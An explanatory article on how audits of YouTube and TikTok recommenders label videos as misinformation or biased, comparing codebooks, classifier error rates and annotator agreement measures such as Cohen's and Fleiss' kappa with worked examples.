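# Measuring misinformation and ideological bias in video recommendations: how audited videos are labelled and how reliable the labels are

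## What an audit of video recommendations records, and why the labels matter

YouTube, TikTok and similar services use software called a recommender to choose which videos each user sees. On YouTube, the recommender fills the home page, the column of suggestions beside the player and the "up next" slot, which plays automatically when a video ends. On TikTok, it fills the For You page, a feed of short videos that continues for as long as the user scrolls. The companies treat these systems as trade secrets, so outsiders who want to know whether a recommender spreads false claims or favours one political side run audits. An audit is a systematic test that records what the recommender shows under known conditions.

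An audit usually reports one figure, such as the share of recommended videos that promote misinformation, or the gap between right-leaning and left-leaning videos in a feed. The platform provides only the list of videos, so somebody has to judge whether each one is misinformation or which way it leans. The figure is calculated from those judgements, and errors in them can make it wrong however carefully the researchers ran the accounts used to collect the recommendations.

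### One audit from start to finish

*An Audit of Misinformation Filter Bubbles on YouTube* (Tomlein, Pecher and colleagues, 2021) tested what YouTube shows someone who watches conspiracy videos, and whether this improves when that person switches to videos that debunk the conspiracies. (A filter bubble is a feed that mostly repeats what the user already believes.) The researchers ran the test in March 2021 with sock puppets, automated accounts that imitate users, because they could decide exactly what each account watched.

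Each account had a date of birth in June 1990, a location in northern Virginia and no stated gender. As a baseline, the software logged in and saved the home page and the results of five searches before the account had watched anything. The account then played 40 popular videos promoting one conspiracy theory, for up to 30 minutes each, followed by 40 videos debunking it. The topics were 9/11, the moon landing, chemtrails, the flat earth and vaccines. After every video, the software saved the suggestions beside the player, usually 20, and then the home page. After every second video, it repeated the five searches, waiting 20 minutes after each so that one search would not affect the next. In a trial, accounts with the same settings had shared only about 70% of their recommendations, so the team ran ten accounts on each topic.

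For each video, the software stored its identifier, its position in the list and any warning notice from YouTube. The title, channel and description came from YouTube's own data interface. Auditors differ in which lists they save. *Empire Amplifier* (2026) describes a YouTube audit run from Kyrgyzstan in which the researchers also recorded the videos that autoplay loaded. But the raw record is always much the same, a very long table of identifiers and positions that doesn't show whether a video is true.

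Five annotators from Tomlein's team watched videos and coded each for stance, meaning whether it promotes, debunks or stays neutral towards a false claim it discusses. They used a separate code for videos that contain no misinformation. The team then turned the codes into a score for each list of videos.

Five years later, machines do more of the labelling. In *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok*, Pecher, Tuna and colleagues (2026) ran 68 sock puppet accounts. Each account first searched for and watched at least 25 videos on its topic, such as vaccination or US politics, then waited a day, and then spent up to about an hour a day on the For You page for 9 or 15 days. A large language model, GPT-4.1, labelled the topic and stance of each video, and the researchers turned the labels into ratios. The labels also determined whether the account watched a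 video to the end, liked it and bookmarked it, or skipped it after a second or two. In a design like this, a wrong label distorts the ratios and also sends TikTok's recommender a false signal about the account, so the later feed is not quite the one the researchers meant to test.

### What bots, browsers and donated histories can show

*A Code-Level Audit of X* (2026) lists five ways of auditing a platform. In a code audit, researchers read the program itself, but companies rarely let them. With the other four methods, researchers infer the algorithm's behaviour from its output. The two that matter most for video are the sock-puppet audit and the crowd-sourced audit, in which real users let researchers see what their accounts receive.

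Sock puppets let researchers control how accounts differ. Two accounts can differ only in, say, which side of an argument they watched, and if enough such pairs get different feeds, the researchers know that this difference is the cause. But sock puppets are less realistic than real users. Juneja, Bhuiyan and Mitra (2023), in *Assessing enactment of content regulation policies*, object that auditors often build a bot's history entirely from misinformation, whereas real people have complicated histories. A share measured on such an account is the share that a very unusual user would get. Pecher and colleagues add that TikTok may treat new accounts differently from established ones. Morosini, Cen and colleagues (2026), in *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*, try to recover some realism by having a language model operate each account in the character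 of an invented person. They ran 1,120 such accounts, on X rather than on a video service.

Juneja and colleagues used the real accounts of 99 US participants, who installed a browser extension that ran in the background for nine days. The extension played 45 chosen videos about the 2020 presidential election, followed the up-next recommendations for five steps from each one, ran 88 searches and saved home pages. It also collected the same material in an incognito window, where YouTube does not personalise, so the difference between the two windows showed how much the participant's history affected the results. Although the histories were real, the viewing and searching during the test were scripted.

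*Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users* (Chen, Nyhan and colleagues, 2022) recorded real people's YouTube viewing rather than scripted viewing. In 2020, a browser extension installed by 1,181 US participants saved a copy of the page whenever they opened a YouTube video. Half of them stayed in the study for 133 days or more. The researchers could see both what people watched and what YouTube suggested beside it. They could not confirm that a participant had looked at a particular suggestion, and nobody can rerun the same period with a different viewing history to see what would have changed.

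Users can also donate their data to researchers. The GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, requires platforms to give users a copy on request. According to *Analyzing User Engagement with TikTok's Short Format Video Recommendations using Data Donations* (2023), a TikTok file includes the videos watched, with their starting times, and the user's likes, searches and shares. Karnam, Dash and colleagues (2025), in *Setting the Course, but Forgetting to Steer*, found that YouTube's watch history covers the user's whole time on the service, TikTok's about six months and Instagram's two weeks at most. They also compared the files from test accounts they ran with their own logs. TikTok's files matched, while YouTube's and Instagram's had gaps.

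A donated viewing history lists what a person watched. On YouTube, it omits the suggestions the person ignored, which are most of them. Less is missing on TikTok, where the For You page plays videos automatically, so the history is fairly close to a list of what the feed showed.

Researchers who label videos late may also miss the misinformation they are looking for, because videos become unavailable over time. *Counting How the Seconds Count* (2025) reports on 100 donated TikTok histories containing 3.9 million unique videos. On average, the researchers could retrieve details for only about 70% of the videos in each history. Some of the others had gone private or disappeared, and there is no reason to think that the missing videos resemble the rest. Juneja and colleagues' hand-labelled set had 124 videos marked as supporting election misinformation, and 67 of these were gone from YouTube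 by the time of the analysis.

Mosnar, Tibensky and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok*, repeated earlier sock-puppet audits, one of them after more than three and a half years, and concluded that the findings of such audits often hold only in the short term.

None of these records alone shows whether the recommender or the viewer is responsible for what the viewer watches. Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023), in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, point out that browsing histories don't include the recommendations, and ordinary audits don't show what the same user would have chosen without them. To address this, they had four bots replay the first 60 videos of a real user's history. One bot then continued with that user's own choices, while the other three followed recommendations.

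Since 29 October 2025, researchers have been able to apply through national regulators for non-public data from the largest platforms under the EU's Digital Services Act, according to the European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency's *FAQs* (2025). According to a policy paper from the Weizenbaum Institute, such data includes personalised recommendation histories. Researchers with access to these histories would not need bots to collect recommendations, but they would still have to label the videos.

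### Why researchers label only some of the videos

How much labelling is that? The answer depends on the difference between a unique video and an appearance, which is one showing of a video in a list. Tomlein and colleagues recorded both:

| Where the videos appeared | Appearances | Unique videos | Appearances per video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beside the player | 78,763 | 8,526 | 9 |
| Search results | 201,404 | 942 | 214 |
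| Home page | 116,479 | 9,977 | 12 |

That makes nearly 400,000 appearances of 17,405 unique videos, some of which turned up in more than one place. Each video needs to be labelled only once. If an annotator needed ten minutes per video, labelling them all would still take about 2,900 hours, not counting the time to check the labels.

The team labelled 2,914 videos by hand. These were only one in six of the unique videos, but they accounted for 255,844 appearances, almost two thirds of the total. The share was this high because the team labelled all the search results, where the same few hundred videos came up repeatedly. For the recommendations beside the player, the annotators covered only the lists from the start of the run and the end of each phase. They did not set out to label the home page, because its videos were the most numerous and overlapped little between accounts. The two-thirds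 figure therefore makes the coverage look better than it is. Nearly four fifths of the appearances it covers are search results, and it gives very little information about the home page, which YouTube users see first.

Because the same videos appear repeatedly, an annotator who mislabels one search result adds one mistake to a count of unique videos but an average of 214 mistakes to a count of appearances.

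When there are too many videos to label by hand, researchers use a classifier, which is software that learns from labelled examples and then labels the rest. Tomlein's team did this in *Auditing YouTube's Recommendation Algorithm for Misinformation Filter Bubbles* (2022), an extended account of the same audit. Juneja and colleagues collected about 47,000 unique videos and had human labels for 1,741. Pecher and colleagues encountered more than 80,000 on TikTok, called manual annotation infeasible, and used human labels only for a test set of 350 videos. In the larger audits, then, software produced nearly all the labels behind the published figures, and human labels were used to train or check it.

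### Counting the errors in an invented feed

To check a classifier, researchers compare its output with reference labels, the labels they treat as correct, usually because an expert gave them or several annotators agreed on them. (Annotators disagree as well; kappa is the usual measure of how far they agree beyond chance.) Take an invented feed of 100 videos, of which 10 promote misinformation according to the reference labels. The prevalence of misinformation, meaning the share of a defined set of content, or of views of it, that falls into the category, is 10%. A classifier now goes through the same videos:

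| Reference label | Classifier flags it | Classifier does not flag it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misinformation | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Not misinformation | 9 | 81 | 90 |
| Total | 17 | 83 | 100 |

A confusion matrix is a table of reference labels against predicted labels, and the usual error rates are ratios of its counts. Recall is the share of true misinformation videos that the classifier flags, here 8 of 10, or 80%. Precision is the share of flagged videos that are misinformation, 8 of 17, or 47%. The false-positive rate is the share of videos outside the category that the classifier wrongly flags, 9 of 90, or 10%. The last two are easy to confuse because both depend on the same nine wrongly flagged videos, but precision is a share of all flagged videos, while the false-positive rate is a share of all videos outside the category.

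This classifier gets 89 out of 100 labels right, but an auditor who counted its flags would report that 17% of the feed is misinformation when the true share is 10%.

The gap widens when the category is rare. Suppose the same classifier, with the same recall and false-positive rate, labels 1,000 videos, of which only 10 promote misinformation. It catches 8 of those and wrongly flags 99 of the other 990. The reported share is now 10.7% instead of 1%, and more than nine in ten flags are false. Misinformation can be this rare in a real audit. In the final data of Juneja and colleagues, mostly labelled by their classifier, 431 of some 47,000 videos supported election misinformation, less than 1%.

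Labelling errors can also cancel out. If the classifier had missed two misinformation videos in the feed of 100 and wrongly flagged two others, the reported share would have matched the true 10% despite four wrong labels. A researcher can also label every video correctly and still misdescribe the feed, by counting unique videos when the question was how often videos appeared, or by assuming that everyone sees what one unusual account received. Anyone reading a published share therefore needs to check separately whether each label is right and whether the total describes the feed.

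## Deciding what counts as a misinformation video

To label videos correctly, annotators need to know what each label means. Researchers define the labels in a codebook, a set of rules for deciding which label a video gets. Codebooks differ a good deal, so when two audits report different shares of misinformation, the researchers may have counted different things, or YouTube may have changed between the audits.

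### Promoting, neutral and debunking

Hussein, Juneja and Mitra (2020), in *Measuring Misinformation in Video Search Platforms*, audited YouTube on five conspiracy theories, which Tomlein and colleagues later reused. The researchers chose only theories that authoritative sources or scientific research clearly contradict. They dropped the disappearance of Malaysia Airlines Flight MH370, for example, because the official investigations had been inconclusive. Annotators therefore only had to record each video's stance, not judge whether the theory was true. This avoids an argument over every video, but it only works for settled questions, and many of the fiercest disputes about misinformation concern unsettled ones.

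The codes run from -1 to 8. Tomlein's team added 9 and 10.

| Code | What the annotator found | How it counts |
|---|---|---|
| -1 | Debunks the theory under audit | Debunking |
| 0 | Discusses the theory without taking a side | Neutral |
| 1 | Promotes the theory | Promoting |
| 2, 3, 4 | Debunks, discusses neutrally or promotes a different false theory | Debunking, neutral or promoting |
| 5 | Contains no misinformation | Neutral |
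| 6 | Not in English | Hussein's team translated and recoded it |
| 7 | Stance unclear | Left out |
| 8 | Gone from YouTube before annotation | Left out |
| 9, 10 | Mocks the theory under audit, or a different one | Debunking |

Codes 2 to 4 exist because some recommended videos are not about the theory under audit. In the 9/11 audit, YouTube recommended a video about conspiracies behind the Kennedy assassination, and the annotators coded it as promoting unrelated misinformation. Hussein and colleagues found 374 videos that promoted the theory under audit and 66 that promoted another one. Including the 66 raises the count of promoting videos by 18%. They belong in the count if the researcher wants to know how much misinformation YouTube recommends to a 9/11 conspiracy theorist, but not if the question is whether it keeps recommending the same theory to that person.

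Code 5 has a larger effect. A television talent show and an even-handed debate about the flat earth both end up as neutral, although only the debate has anything to do with misinformation. Of the 2,914 videos that Tomlein and colleagues labelled, 244 promoted misinformation, 628 debunked or mocked it, 184 discussed it neutrally and 1,829 contained none. The promoting videos are therefore 8% of all labelled videos but 23% of those that deal with misinformation. Audits also differed on where to draw the line between codes 0 and 5. Hussein's team put television footage of the damage on 9/11 under 0, while Tomlein's put original news coverage of the attacks under 5. Moving videos between these two codes changes the 23% but not the 8%.

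Both teams count mockery as debunking. One of Hussein's examples is a clip of the comedian Bill Maher throwing 9/11 conspiracy theorists out of his show. People can mock a theory without giving any reason to think it false, so a feed with a high debunking score may contain little evidence. Because Tomlein uses separate codes, other researchers can at least exclude the jokes and recalculate the score.

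Leaving out videos that have disappeared can bias an audit, because videos promoting misinformation disappear more often than others. KInIT, the Slovak institute where Tomlein's team works, checked every week whether the videos in the team's dataset were still online. After three years, about 21% of the promoting videos had gone, against about 6% of the debunking and neutral ones. Among the promoting videos, 32% of the seeds, which the researchers had picked for the bots to watch, disappeared, compared with 10% of those the bots came across. If a tenth of a feed promoted misinformation, and its promoting videos vanished at that 10% rate and the rest at 6%, a researcher labelling three years late would still find 9.6%, which is a small error. The error could be large for election videos, since more than half of the hand-labelled supporting videos in Juneja's audit had gone by the time of the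 analysis.

### Pseudoscience and conspiracy theories

Papadamou, Zannettou and colleagues (2020), in *It is just a flu*, audited YouTube on COVID-19, vaccines, masks and the flat earth. They sorted videos into science, pseudoscience and irrelevant. A video was pseudoscience if it met at least one of four criteria:

- It holds a view that goes against the scientific consensus.
- It consists of self-fulfilling or unfalsifiable statements. The researchers' example is meditation.
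- It develops hypotheses without testing them by the scientific method, as astrology does.
- It explains events as secret plots by powerful forces.

This criterion covers much more than a list of five conspiracy theories. YouTube's December 2019 blog post *The Four Rs of Responsibility, Part 2* puts the daily watch time of meditation videos above that of borderline content (YouTube's name for videos that almost break its rules) and harmful misinformation combined. An auditor who took the second criterion literally and applied it to everything people watch would therefore find more meditation than misinformation, measured by watch time. Papadamou's searches were on other topics, so meditation probably had little effect on their results. It could matter more on a home page, where YouTube offers videos on any subject.

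This codebook splits videos that debunk conspiracy theories between two labels. A debunking video counts as "science" if its subject is scientific, such as the safety of 5G. Otherwise it counts as "irrelevant", as with videos debunking Pizzagate, a false story about a child-abuse ring in a Washington pizzeria. The researchers then merged the two labels into one category, "other", so a feed of debunking videos cannot be distinguished from a feed of unrelated videos such as cartoons.

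Faddoul, Chaslot and Farid (2020), in *A longitudinal analysis of YouTube's promotion of conspiracy videos*, used a very similar list. They looked for videos whose central thesis explains events as secret plots, contradicts the scientific consensus, relies on supposed privileged information instead of evidence, and is self-fulfilling or unfalsifiable. A video had to fit this description "by and large", whereas Papadamou's annotators needed only one match. An astrology video qualifies as pseudoscience but hardly as a conspiracy video, since it alleges no plot. Under the one-match rule, read literally, an accurate documentary about Watergate is also pseudoscience, because Watergate was a secret plot by powerful people, though an annotator would presumably use common sense and ignore the rule. Faddoul and colleagues concede that deciding whether a video is conspiratorial "is not always clear-cut".

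Their category has no fixed list of topics. Between October 2018 and February 2020, they saw few recommendations of videos about the flat earth, miracle cures or 9/11, the three subjects YouTube had publicly promised to deal with. They saw many more about aliens, ancient technology, the end of the world and QAnon, a conspiracy theory about a secret cabal in the US government. An audit restricted to the three subjects YouTube named would have made it look much better.

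Another problem with using scientific consensus as the standard is that it can change after the annotators have finished. Papadamou's team collected its videos in August 2020 and based the label "science" on the consensus and official data. In September 2020, the US fact-checking site PolitiFact gave its harshest rating, "Pants on Fire", to the claim that people had made the COVID-19 virus in a laboratory. In May 2021, it withdrew the verdict because scientists now disputed the point more widely. Facebook stopped removing posts that called the virus man-made in the same month. The claim had gone from false to unresolved, so two annotators following the same rules a year apart could have given the same video different labels.

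Each label needs to include the date it was assigned. If researchers also record the evidence for it, others can find and redo outdated labels instead of discarding the whole set.

### Videos about a disputed election

Juneja and colleagues studied fraud claims about the 2020 US presidential election, a subject on which there was no scientific consensus. They used earlier research on false election narratives and YouTube's own content policy as references. Two annotators discussed their first videos several times and still disagreed on a third of them, so the team brought in more researchers and an outside specialist and refined the labelling rules.

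The main labels are supporting, neutral and opposing, with another for irrelevant videos. Some of the rules deal with cases that the other codebooks leave to the annotator:

- A video that merely shows dumped mail or destroyed ballots does not count as supporting misinformation. It does count if the maker uses the incident to push a narrative, for instance that nobody can trust postal voting.
- A live hearing or press conference that highlights fraud claims counts as supporting if the title, description and opening of the video add no context.
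- Satire that makes fun of the false claims counts as opposing.

The rule on live video makes sense from the viewer's side, because someone who watches witnesses allege fraud for three hours without contradiction hears only the allegation. But the rule means that a complete, unedited recording of a public hearing can count as misinformation because of what the uploader left out of the description. The team labelled a recording of the first presidential debate as neutral, although a candidate can also make false claims that go uncorrected. The difference seems to be that the hearing was about fraud and the debate was not. That distinction is reasonable, but two careful people could draw the line differently.

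Annotators also need to know what information to use. Juneja's annotators checked the title and description, then the content, and then considered the channel's bias. They searched the web for people and events they didn't recognise. They ignored viewers' comments because these could mislead. For example, the comments under a plain demonstration of Dominion voting machines made the video look like support for the fraud claims. Hussein and colleagues, however, had relied on comments to code a Spanish documentary about 9/11 as debunking.

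Considering the channel's bias helps annotators label ambiguous videos, but it causes a problem when the labels are used to study bias. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether election misinformation comes mostly from right-wing channels. If annotators have leaned towards "supporting" whenever the channel was right-wing, any link the researcher finds will partly reflect how the videos were labelled.

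Juneja and colleagues disclose that all their annotators, and the outside specialist, were on the left or centre-left, and that this may have affected how they saw the videos and wrote the rules. Their politics don't show that any label is wrong, and the core claim, that widespread fraud decided the election, is false whoever labels the video. The risk of bias is in judgement calls, such as deciding when footage of a real incident starts to promote a narrative. Annotators who share a political outlook may agree on such cases and still be wrong in the same direction.

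One drawback of relying on YouTube's policy is that YouTube can change it. In June 2023, soon after Juneja's audit came out, the company stopped removing videos that falsely claimed widespread fraud in the 2020 election, although the facts about the election had not changed. According to *YouTube will “protect free expression” by pulling back on content moderation*, the company also changed its instructions for videos in the public interest. Moderators used to remove such a video if a quarter of its content broke the rules, and the threshold is now half. Some flexibility is deliberate. Adgully's *How YouTube develops its policies to curb harmful content* describes outside experts helping the company to adapt when guidance changes quickly, as it did with COVID-19. An auditor can fairly use the policy to test whether YouTube enforces its own rules, but using it to define misinformation ties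 the label to decisions that YouTube may make for reasons other than accuracy.

### Two meanings of "borderline"

In January 2019, YouTube introduced the category of borderline content for videos that come close to breaking its Community Guidelines. It promised to recommend fewer of these videos, and fewer that could misinform users in harmful ways, such as those promoting a fake miracle cure or claiming the earth is flat.

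YouTube says outside evaluators rate which videos are borderline, and a spokesperson told Gizmodo that the company does not determine this itself. The evaluators assess whether a video promotes unsubstantiated conspiracy theories or verifiably inaccurate information. They use the public guidelines that Google wrote for rating search results, which are more than 160 pages long. A video receives up to nine opinions, and doctors advise on videos about specific medical treatments. YouTube then trains machine-learning models on the evaluators' consensus and uses them to review hundreds of thousands of hours of video a day.

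Critics found this too vague. Holtvluwer, in *YouTube attempts to improve recommendations by burying controversial, borderline content*, argued that unless YouTube set clear standards, it would slowly push dissenting voices out of the conversation. He has a point about transparency, because outsiders can read the guidelines but also need the ratings and the model's threshold to check how YouTube applied them to a particular video. Using many evaluators protects creators against one person's prejudice, but less so against a prejudice that most of the evaluators share or that the guidelines contain.

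The lack of access also makes YouTube's claims about its progress hard to compare with anyone else's. In the December 2019 post, the company reported an average 70% drop in US watch time of borderline content and harmful misinformation recommended from channels the viewer didn't subscribe to. Faddoul and colleagues found that recommendations of conspiracy videos, weighted by the popularity of the video they appeared beside, were only 40% less common than when YouTube announced its measures. Both figures can be right, because YouTube measured watch time of a category that only it can identify, while the researchers counted recommendations in a category they defined.

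European fact-checkers use the word "borderline" for something else. In Science Feedback's *Second Measurement of the State of Online Disinformation in Europe*, professional fact-checkers labelled posts and videos from six platforms for a project called SIMODS. They chose between nine categories. Five of them enter the analysis:

- **Mis/disinformation** makes or plainly implies a claim that fact-checkers can show to be false or misleading, and that could harm the public.
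- **Credible and informative** content gives accurate information about important public matters.
- **Borderline** content feeds a misleading narrative without necessarily containing an outright falsehood.
- **Abusive** content is harmful in other ways, such as hate speech or spam, and contains no misinformation.
- **Unverifiable** content, such as opinion, can't be classed as either credible or false.

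The fact-checkers set aside the other four: irrelevant, in another language, deleted and "don't know".

YouTube calls a video borderline when it almost breaks a rule, even if it is completely false, whereas Science Feedback uses the term for videos that mislead while staying more or less within the facts. A video selling a fake cancer cure could therefore be borderline under YouTube's definition and mis/disinformation under Science Feedback's. This is one reason YouTube's statement that borderline content is a fraction of 1% of viewing is not comparable with the SIMODS figures, in which TikTok's share rises from about 25% to 43% once borderline and abusive content are included.

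Science Feedback has a good reason for the category, citing vaccine research which found that accurate but deceptive content did more to discourage vaccination than content flagged as false, because far more of it was in circulation. But this label is also the most open to the charge of political judgement, because a fact-checker who calls a true statement borderline has to decide which narrative it supports and that the narrative is misleading. The mis/disinformation label is easier to defend, since the fact-checker can point to a claim and the evidence against it.

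Researchers and fact-checkers have answered criticism of their labels mainly by pointing to their procedures. Tomlein and colleagues worried about wrongly branding creators as conspiracists, so annotators reported the videos they were unsure about, and colleagues rechecked those videos until they agreed. Science Feedback acknowledges an "inevitable degree of subjectivity" and lets its fact-checkers label opinions "unverifiable". A second fact-checker independently labels a fifth of the sample, the two discuss their differences, and the published margins of error widen the more they disagree. These procedures are a strong answer to the complaint that labels depend on one person's whim, but a weaker one to the complaint that fact-checkers as a group lean one way, because the second fact-checker may share that leaning. Publishing the labelled videos is a better answer to that complaint, since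 critics can then name the ones they dispute.

The fact-checkers do not try to judge intent. The European Union's Code of Conduct on Disinformation defines disinformation partly by an intent to deceive the public or make money. Amarasinghe, Romano and colleagues (2026) explain in *Uncertainty-Aware Estimation of Mis/Disinformation Prevalence on Social Media* that SIMODS dropped this criterion because establishing intent requires evidence of the maker's goals, incentives, past behaviour or coordination with others, which the content alone rarely provides. Leaving intent out matters little when measuring what a recommender shows people, because a false cancer cure is equally dangerous to a viewer whether or not the seller believes in it.

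### Three difficult videos

Imagine that all six teams had to label the same three videos about an election:

- **The press conference.** Lawyers falsely claim that officials secretly rigged the vote. The uploader streams it live and adds no comment.
- **The satire.** A comedian makes fun of people who believe the vote was rigged.
- **The clip.** Real footage shows a postal worker dumping ballots. A voice-over suggests that nobody should trust postal voting, but says nothing false and alleges no plot.

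Only Juneja's codebook has an explicit rule for all three. The other entries come from applying the written definitions, and "probably" marks those where a careful annotator might disagree.

| Codebook | Press conference | Satire | Clip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hussein and colleagues | Probably promoting | Debunking | Probably promoting |
| Tomlein and colleagues | Probably promoting | Mockery, counted as debunking | Probably promoting |
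| Papadamou and colleagues | Pseudoscience | Irrelevant | Probably irrelevant |
| Faddoul and colleagues | Probably conspiratorial | Not conspiratorial | Probably not conspiratorial |
| Juneja and colleagues | Supporting | Opposing | Supporting |
| Science Feedback | Mis/disinformation | Irrelevant | Borderline |

The press conference causes the least disagreement, although "pseudoscience" is a poor term for a false claim about an election. The label applies only because the lawyers allege a secret plot.

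None of the teams would count the satire as misinformation. Hussein, Tomlein and Juneja would let it offset misinformation elsewhere in the feed, while Science Feedback would leave it out of the calculation. Other researchers are more suspicious of satire. *A Survey of Information Disorder on Video-Sharing Platforms* (2025) includes it in a list of search terms for harmful or misleading information, alongside disinformation and conspiracy. Labelling satire also requires annotators to consider intent again, because they have to recognise that the comedian is joking, and some viewers of a deadpan parody will not realise this.

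The codebooks differ most on how to label the clip. Everything in it is true, so a fact-checker has nothing to rebut, and it alleges no plot, so it hardly fits a definition based on conspiracies. Only a codebook that considers a video's narrative would label it misinformation.

These differences can substantially change the result an audit reports for the same set of videos. For example, a feed of 20 videos might contain two such press conferences, four satires, three clips and eleven accurate news reports. Under Juneja's rules, five of the 20 support misinformation, or 25%. Under Faddoul's, only the two press conferences count, or 10%. Science Feedback's main figure leaves out the satires and the borderline clips, so it is two out of 13, or 15%. If the clips count as problematic content, the figure becomes five out of 16, or 31%.

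Researchers therefore must use the same codebook in both audits to compare them properly. Tomlein and colleagues kept Hussein's scoring rules for this reason. They relabelled the seed videos Hussein's team had published, which also showed how often two groups of annotators with nearly the same rules disagree.

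## Human labelling and how far annotators agree

Two careful people can apply the same codebook to the same video and still label it differently. To measure how often this happens, auditors have several people label some of the videos independently and compare the results. When two people disagree about a video, at least one of them is wrong, but high agreement doesn't prove that the labels are right, because annotators can make the same mistake.

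### Agreement beyond chance

The simplest measure is raw agreement, the share of videos that both annotators label the same way. Some of that agreement is luck. Two people who tossed coins instead of watching the videos would agree on about half of them. Cohen's kappa, the usual measure for two annotators, subtracts the luck:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

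Chance agreement is how often the two would agree if each used every label as often as before but assigned the labels at random. Suppose that Anna and Ben label 100 videos on a topic where misinformation is common, and then another 100 from a feed where it is rare:

| | Common | Rare |
|---|---|---|
| Both say misinformation | 40 | 2 |
| Only Anna says misinformation | 10 | 8 |
| Only Ben says misinformation | 5 | 7 |
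| Neither says misinformation | 45 | 83 |
| Raw agreement | 85% | 85% |
| Chance agreement | 50% | 82.8% |
| Kappa | 0.70 | 0.13 |

In the first set, Anna flags 50 videos and Ben flags 45. By chance alone, they would both flag 0.50 × 0.45 = 22.5% of the videos and both pass 0.50 × 0.55 = 27.5%, so they would agree on 50%. They actually agree on 85%, so kappa is (0.85 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.70. In the second set, Anna flags 10 and Ben flags 9. Because both pass nearly everything, they would agree on 82.8% of the videos by chance, and kappa falls to (0.85 − 0.828) / (1 − 0.828) = 0.13.

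Anna and Ben disagree on 15 videos in each set, but the drop in kappa matters to an auditor who wants to count misinformation. Anna or Ben flagged 17 videos in the second set, and they agreed on only two of those. The 85% agreement comes almost entirely from videos that nobody would mistake for misinformation. However, a few labels can change kappa a lot when the category is rare, so it is best to publish the whole table.

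Another version, free-marginal kappa, ignores how often the annotators use each label and sets chance agreement at one half whenever there are two labels. *Can RAG-Based QA Stay Neutral?* (2026), a study of political slant in AI-generated answers, uses it for two annotators who judged whether news articles covered particular facts. They agreed on 83.5% of their decisions, which gives a kappa of 0.669. Anna and Ben would score 0.70 on both sets by this method, so it would not reveal the problem with the rare category.

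Fleiss' kappa measures agreement among three or more annotators. For each video, the researcher calculates the share of annotator pairs that agree. With three annotators, this is 1 if all agree, a third if only two do and 0 if all differ. The average over all videos is the observed agreement. To get chance agreement, the researcher calculates each label's share of all annotations, squares these shares and adds them. Observed and chance agreement then go into the same formula as for Cohen's kappa.

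### YouTube in 2019 and 2021

At least two members of Tomlein's team relabelled each seed video from Hussein's 2019 audit. Tomlein and colleagues report a Cohen's kappa of 0.815 among themselves and 0.688 between their labels and the original ones. Two of Hussein's annotators had earlier reached 0.80 on 158 videos. Agreement was therefore about equally high within each team but lower between the teams, although they used nearly the same codebook. This suggests that each team had developed its own habits in applying the rules.

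If the three stances were equally common, annotators would disagree on about 12% of videos at a kappa of 0.815 and about 21% at 0.688.

After this test, the team assigned only one annotator to each new video. Colleagues rechecked only the videos that the annotator had marked as uncertain, roughly one in every 10 to 20, so they would not catch wrong labels that the annotator was confident about. The 0.815 also applies only to the seed videos, which are probably easier to label than the videos YouTube recommends, because researchers choose seeds to represent a stance.

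The gap between the teams matters because Tomlein and colleagues compared their results with Hussein's, topic by topic. The scores run from −1 (every video debunks the theory) to 1 (every video promotes it), and the search scores give more weight to the top results. The recommendations are the first six videos offered to accounts that had been watching conspiracy videos.

| Topic | Search, 2019 | Search, 2021 | Recommendations, 2019 | Recommendations, 2021 |
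|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9/11 | −0.16 | −0.06 | 0.14 | 0.26 |
| Chemtrails | −0.20 | −0.47 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| Flat earth | −0.58 | −0.41 | −0.16 | −0.15 |
| Moon landing | −0.60 | −0.59 | −0.08 | −0.32 |
| Vaccines | −0.80 | −0.63 | −0.28 | 0.00 |

Only three of these changes were statistically significant. Results on vaccines got worse in both search and recommendations, and recommendations on the moon landing got better. Across all topics, the search score went from −0.46 to −0.42 and the recommendation score from −0.07 to −0.04, but neither change was significant. The team concluded that YouTube had not clearly improved, despite its promises.

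Hussein's annotators produced the 2019 labels and Tomlein's produced the 2021 labels. If one team tends to call a video neutral where the other would call it debunking, the score changes even if YouTube has not changed. Each such disagreement moves a video's score by one point, so in the worst case, with the teams disagreeing on 21% of videos and always in the same direction, the average would shift by 0.21. Real disagreements partly cancel out, so the true effect is probably much smaller. Still, 0.21 is more than the change in the vaccine search score and not much less than the changes in the recommendation scores for vaccines (0.28) and the moon landing (0.24). The significance tests account for random variation in the lists but not for a difference in labelling habits.

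The vaccine results also show why it helps to check the share of videos with each label as well as the score. In search, debunking videos fell from 85% to 61% and neutral ones rose from 12% to 35%, so misinformation hardly increased. Tomlein and colleagues think new videos about COVID-19 may be the reason, which is plausible. Labelling habits could also produce this change, since a news report that mentions a rumour and briefly corrects it could be labelled debunking or neutral. The change in recommendations is more worrying, because videos promoting vaccine misinformation rose from 1% to 8%, and two teams are less likely to differ so much on whether a video is against vaccines.

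The audits also differed in other ways. Tomlein's accounts watched 40 videos instead of the 20 that Hussein's watched, and Tomlein's team ran each test ten times instead of once. The videos on YouTube had changed too. For example, searches for chemtrails now returned a Lana Del Rey song with the word in its title.

To separate differences in labelling from changes on YouTube, one team could label a mixture of videos from both years without knowing which year each came from. A quicker check would be to publish the confusion matrix for the relabelled seeds, which would show whether one team was consistently more lenient, whereas kappa measures only how much the teams disagreed. Without either check, the claim that YouTube had not improved is less secure than it looks, because the difference between the teams could as easily hide a modest improvement as create a false decline.

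### Crowd workers at three cents a label

Papadamou's team hired 992 people through Appen, a crowdsourcing company, to label about 6,650 videos as science, pseudoscience or irrelevant. Three workers labelled each video, at $0.03 a label, for a total of about $600. To earn the US federal minimum wage, a worker would have to label a video every 15 seconds, which isn't long enough to watch much of it. The researchers acknowledge that the pay was low and say that it was what the budget allowed.

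To qualify, workers had to give at least three of five test videos the same label the paper's first author had given them. Someone guessing at random would pass about one time in five.

Fleiss' kappa was 0.14. It rose to 0.24 after the team dropped the 915 videos on which all three workers had chosen different labels. The rise is not evidence of better labelling, because dropping such videos raises kappa even when the labels are random. If three workers chose among three labels at random, kappa would be 0 and all three would differ on 22% of the videos. Deleting those videos would raise kappa to 0.14.

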